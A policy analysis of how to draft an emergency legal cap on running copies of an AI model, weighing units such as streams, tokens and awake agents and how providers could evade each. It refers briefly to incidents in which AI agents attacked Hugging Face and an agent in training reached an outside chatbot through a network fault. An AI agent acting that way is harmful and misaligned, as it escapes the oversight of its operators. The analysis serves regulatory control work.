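*EU AI Act* (2024), the copy of the Act in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines "AI system", "general-purpose AI model", "provider", "deployer" and many other terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that extra duties then apply.

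The Commission can add other models to this class. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include a model's scalability and its number of registered end-users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This threshold counts business users, each of which might run one agent or 10,000.

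Companies can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. It lists rapid inference, parallelisation and the number of users among the possible sources of risk, but doesn't limit any of them.

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) sets out the Act's nearest equivalent to an emergency cap. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A cap on copies might count as a restriction, but nobody can be sure until the Commission tries it.

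California and New York regulate "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are nearly identical, because New York rewrote its law to follow California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

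Both state laws could alert a government to an emergency, though perhaps too late. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A population of agents that doubled every day would grow eightfold in 72 hours and about 33,000-fold in 15 days.

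*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, and puts the number of OpenAI agents involved at over a thousand. The ban depends on what an AI system can do, but the number of copies could still matter indirectly. If a thousand cooperating agents count as one AI system, they might meet a definition that none of them meets alone.

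A drafter therefore has to write four clauses from scratch that specify which weights the cap covers, whose copies it adds together, what period it uses and what unit it counts.

### Which weights are the same model

If the order covers only one file of weights, the provider can change a few numbers and call the result a new model.

The European Commission faced a similar problem in its guidelines for the AI Act. It treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities, and counts everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. It cites compression, merging and distillation (training one model on another's output) as reasons why a narrower definition would be hard to apply.

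A cap could apply the same rule to a provider's own versions of a model, although the rule would sometimes group versions that behave differently. If Anthropic built Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 from the same pre-training run, they would share one limit, even though Mythos 5.1 misbehaved far less often in the company's simulated exercise.

The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies a model. As a rule of thumb, that company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. This test is reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation but poor for deciding which weights are dangerous, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and a long one may leave its hacking skills intact. An emergency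 cap should include every descendant of the listed weights, regardless of who made it or how much training it had.

Distilled models are harder to deal with because they can have entirely different weights. New York's original law covered them. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state later removed that part.

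A drafter who wants to bring it back has two problems. The first is that the internet is full of text from popular models, so almost any new model may have learned from some of it. The Commission faced this problem when it decided how to count the computation behind a model's training data, and it leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data. A cap could ignore public text too.

The second problem is that testing whether two models have similar capabilities takes time. In an emergency, the order could presume that they are similar and let the provider prove otherwise. The AI Act already works like this. A provider whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

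The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests what the evidence might be. A company can treat a new model as similarly safe to an accepted one if it scores no higher on relevant tests of capability and the company knows of no difference, and foresees no new scenario, that would materially raise the risk. The first clause could therefore read:

The capped model means the weights listed in this order and any weights derived from them by further training, merging or changing the number format. It also includes any other model trained on the capped model's output, excluding public text, to have similar capabilities. A version stops counting only when the authority tests it and finds that it does not pose the danger named in this order.

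### Whose copies, and over what period

The order should cover everyone who runs the weights. A drafter who borrows terms from existing laws could easily leave someone out.

| Term | Meaning in the law | Copies a cap would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (AI Act) | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name | Those run by a cloud company that hosts someone else's model |
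| Deployer (AI Act) | Whoever uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes | A hobbyist's swarm of 300 subagents |
| Deploy (California and New York) | To make a model available to a third party | The developer's own agents |
| Frontier developer (California and New York) | Whoever trained the model, or began to | Those run by anyone who only downloaded the weights |

The meaning of "deploy" would create the largest gap. A cap on deployed copies would have missed nearly all the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, because they ran an unreleased model.

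Two other terms are more useful. Both states define an affiliate as a person or company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, which would stop a provider from hiding copies in a subsidiary. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group of people "acting in concert", so it would cover an operator who divides agents among friends' accounts. It leaves out government bodies, so the order would have to name those separately. The second clause could read:

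The limits apply to every person, company or public body that runs the capped model, whether for itself or for others. Each one's total includes copies run by its affiliates and by anyone acting in concert with it.

A government that orders a 50% cut also needs a starting figure. The provider's average over the previous three months is hard to inflate, but it doesn't show the daily peak. On DeepSeek's service in February 2025, the peak number of servers was 23% above the average. Half the average would have been 41% of the peak, so customers would have noticed the cut most at busy times.

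If several companies host the model, each can be limited to half its own average. A company that ran no copies before the order would then have a limit of zero, which prevents new hosts from opening to take the work that others refuse.

The order must also fix the period over which the provider has to stay within its limit. Suppose the limit is an average of 4,000 streams over a day. A provider with room for 16,000 could run that many for six hours and none for the other 18. During those six hours, it would have four times as many streams as the government intended. The third clause could therefore read:

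Each limit is a share of the average over the three months before this order. The number of streams must stay within its limit at every moment, and tokens per second must stay within theirs in every minute. An agent counts if it was awake at any time in the last ten minutes.

### Halving an invented provider

The unit is the hardest of the four to choose, as a hypothetical provider shows. It has 40 replicas, each running 200 streams out of a possible 400. Of the 8,000 streams running, 3,000 serve people chatting and 5,000 serve agents. It also has 60,000 open sessions, most of them idle.

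Customers have registered 20,000 root agents with the provider, and 1,000 of them are awake. Each awake root agent is waiting for five subagents, which are all generating text, so 6,000 agents are awake in total. Every stream produces 50 tokens per second, and the provider's total output is 400,000 tokens per second.

The government is worried about the agents and orders the provider to halve its running copies. The provider wants to keep as much agent work as it can, because agents bring in the most money.

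| What the order halves | The provider's response | Chat streams left | Agent streams left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas, to 20 | Runs 400 streams on each | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Sessions, to 30,000 | Closes idle ones | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Registered agents, to 10,000 | Deletes sleeping ones | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Awake root agents, to 500 | Lets each have ten subagents | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| All awake agents, to 3,000 | Keeps 500 roots with five subagents each | 3,000 | 2,500 |
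| Streams, to 4,000 | Closes every chat first | 0 | 4,000 |
| Tokens per second, to 200,000 | Runs every stream at half speed | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Four of the seven orders stop no agent work, although fuller replicas may run each stream more slowly. Even after an order halves the number of awake agents, the 2,500 remaining subagents could restore all 5,000 agent streams by each sending two requests at once.

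An order that halves the number of streams removes every chat, which the government wasn't worried about, but only a fifth of the agent streams.

Halving the provider's tokens leaves every agent running. The provider could also close the chats and use their tokens for the agents, which would then slow only from 50 to 40 tokens per second. At that speed, an attack that takes 100,000 tokens would last 42 minutes instead of 33. If the provider slowed all its streams equally, the attack would last 67 minutes.

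The government could solve the problem with the chats by requiring the provider to halve only the streams that can act. The provider would then have to cut its 5,000 agent streams to 2,500, and closing chats wouldn't count toward the cut. But the provider could still speed up the remaining streams, and all 5,000 subagents could stay active by taking turns on them. The government would have to count more than one unit to prevent both.

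### Rulings on hard cases

Any rule about streams that can act must say how to treat text generated outside ordinary user requests. The largest source of such text is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A single training step with 512 tasks and 16 attempts at each has 8,192 streams, more than the hypothetical provider's entire service runs.

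The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot through a network fault, and a cap with the same exclusion could have missed that agent. Training streams should therefore count whenever a program carries out their output. The weights change at every step, but the first clause covers all the versions. Training in which the model only learns to predict existing text has no streams, so it doesn't count. A developer that has to pause a run can save the weights and continue later.

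Copies running in safety tests should count toward the cap, because an agent can do just as much harm during a test. The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and AISI both began with one. An exemption would also tempt providers to call ordinary work a test. The European Commission does leave safety tests out when it adds up the computation used in training, but its reason is that they don't make the model more capable.

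The government does need some tests to help show whether it can lift the cap. It could reserve 50 agents with no internet access for them. If the tests required 122 runs, as many as in AISI's exercise, and each run took ten hours, the 50 agents would finish in 30 hours.

A model might summarise a million documents in an overnight batch job. Each document should count as a running copy only while the model is writing its summary, not while it waits in the queue. With 1,000 streams each writing 50 tokens per second, and 500 tokens per summary, the job takes just under three hours.

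Whether those streams can act depends on what happens to the summaries. If employees read them the next day, the streams only produce text for a reader. If a program emails each summary to a customer at eight o'clock, the streams can act, even though the emails go out hours after the summaries are written. The provider can't tell from the requests which case applies, so the customer has to declare it.

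Suppose an agent's program asks for 100 answers to one question and carries out only the best. All 100 streams should count, because while the model is writing, the provider can't know which answer will be used, and the other 99 make a good answer more likely. The Commission treats training data the same way. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

The last case is a small model that drafts tokens for a large one to check. Suppose the small model drafts five tokens, and the large model keeps the first three and replaces the fourth with its own choice. This adds four tokens to a single text, so it should count as one stream and four tokens. Without this rule, a provider that distilled the small model from the large one might have to count the same text twice, because the order covers both models.

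The stream should count against the model that makes the final choice. If the capped model only drafts for a larger model outside the cap, its drafts don't count. A provider could abuse this rule by using a checker that approves almost every draft, which leaves the capped model writing the text. An inspector could test for this by switching off the drafts, because a genuine checker would write equally good answers without them, but more slowly.

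### A combined rule and its costs

The provider can recognise most streams that can act, because their requests come with a list of tools. But an operator could leave out the list and have its program search ordinary text for commands. The fourth clause should therefore presume that a stream can act. It should also hold all other streams at their previous number, so that a provider can't relabel agents as chats and run them in addition to the real ones. It could read:

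1. A stream can act unless the provider shows that only people will read its output. Several answers to one request are separate streams.
2. Streams that can act must not exceed half their average number, or produce more than half their average total of tokens per second. Other streams must not exceed their average number.
3. Awake agents, including root agents and all their subagents, must not exceed half their average number.
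4. Safety tests that the authority has approved do not count toward these limits. They may use up to 50 agents at once, without internet access.

The provider can apply the limits on streams and tokens immediately from its own records, but it can't apply the limit on agents until operators report their trees.

For the invented provider, the rule gives these figures:

| | Before the order | Limit |
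|---|---|---|
| Streams that can act | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Tokens per second from those streams | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| Other streams | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Awake agents | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The provider's earlier responses no longer work. Fuller replicas don't change any of these counts, extra subagents count toward the agent limit, faster streams use more of the token limit, and closing chats doesn't make room for more agents. Agent output halves, but if the chats continue at the same speed, total output falls by only 31%, to 275,000 tokens per second.

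Somebody still has to decide which customers lose their agents. If each root belongs to a different customer, the provider could keep 500 trees intact and stop the other 500, or keep all 1,000 roots and allow each two subagents. The second option seems fairer, but the waiting roots would take up a third of the places under the cap, leaving only 2,000 subagents working. Agent work would fall by 60% unless the subagents worked faster or sent several requests at once.

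Waiting agents could cause a worse problem. If agents waiting on hour-long tests hold all 3,000 places, no other agent can start, even though the model is producing nothing for any agent.

The presumption that streams can act will also cover harmless work. It would apply to a shop's program that translates reviews and posts them on the shop's website, because no person reads the translations first. The shop might lose the service for the whole emergency, although a mistranslated review is hardly dangerous. The government could exempt such uses one at a time, but each exemption takes staff who may be busy with the emergency itself.

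The count of agents will inevitably contain some error because it relies on thousands of operators' reports. The European Commission accepts estimates of training computation with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. With the same margin, the invented provider could report 3,000 awake agents when it had 3,900, so a reported cut of 50% would actually be a cut of 35%. The provider's own counts of streams and tokens don't need such a margin.

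The combined rule is also complicated. When officials recommend changes to the definitions in California's law, they must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A provider can easily check whether it runs the listed weights, but it may have to argue about whether a distilled model counts. Outsiders can't verify the number of agents without the operators' records.

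The third limit causes most of this difficulty. Without it, the invented provider could keep all 6,000 agents awake and in contact with one another, taking turns to use 2,500 streams. A government worried only about how much work the agents do could leave the limit out, and then it wouldn't need operators to report on their trees.
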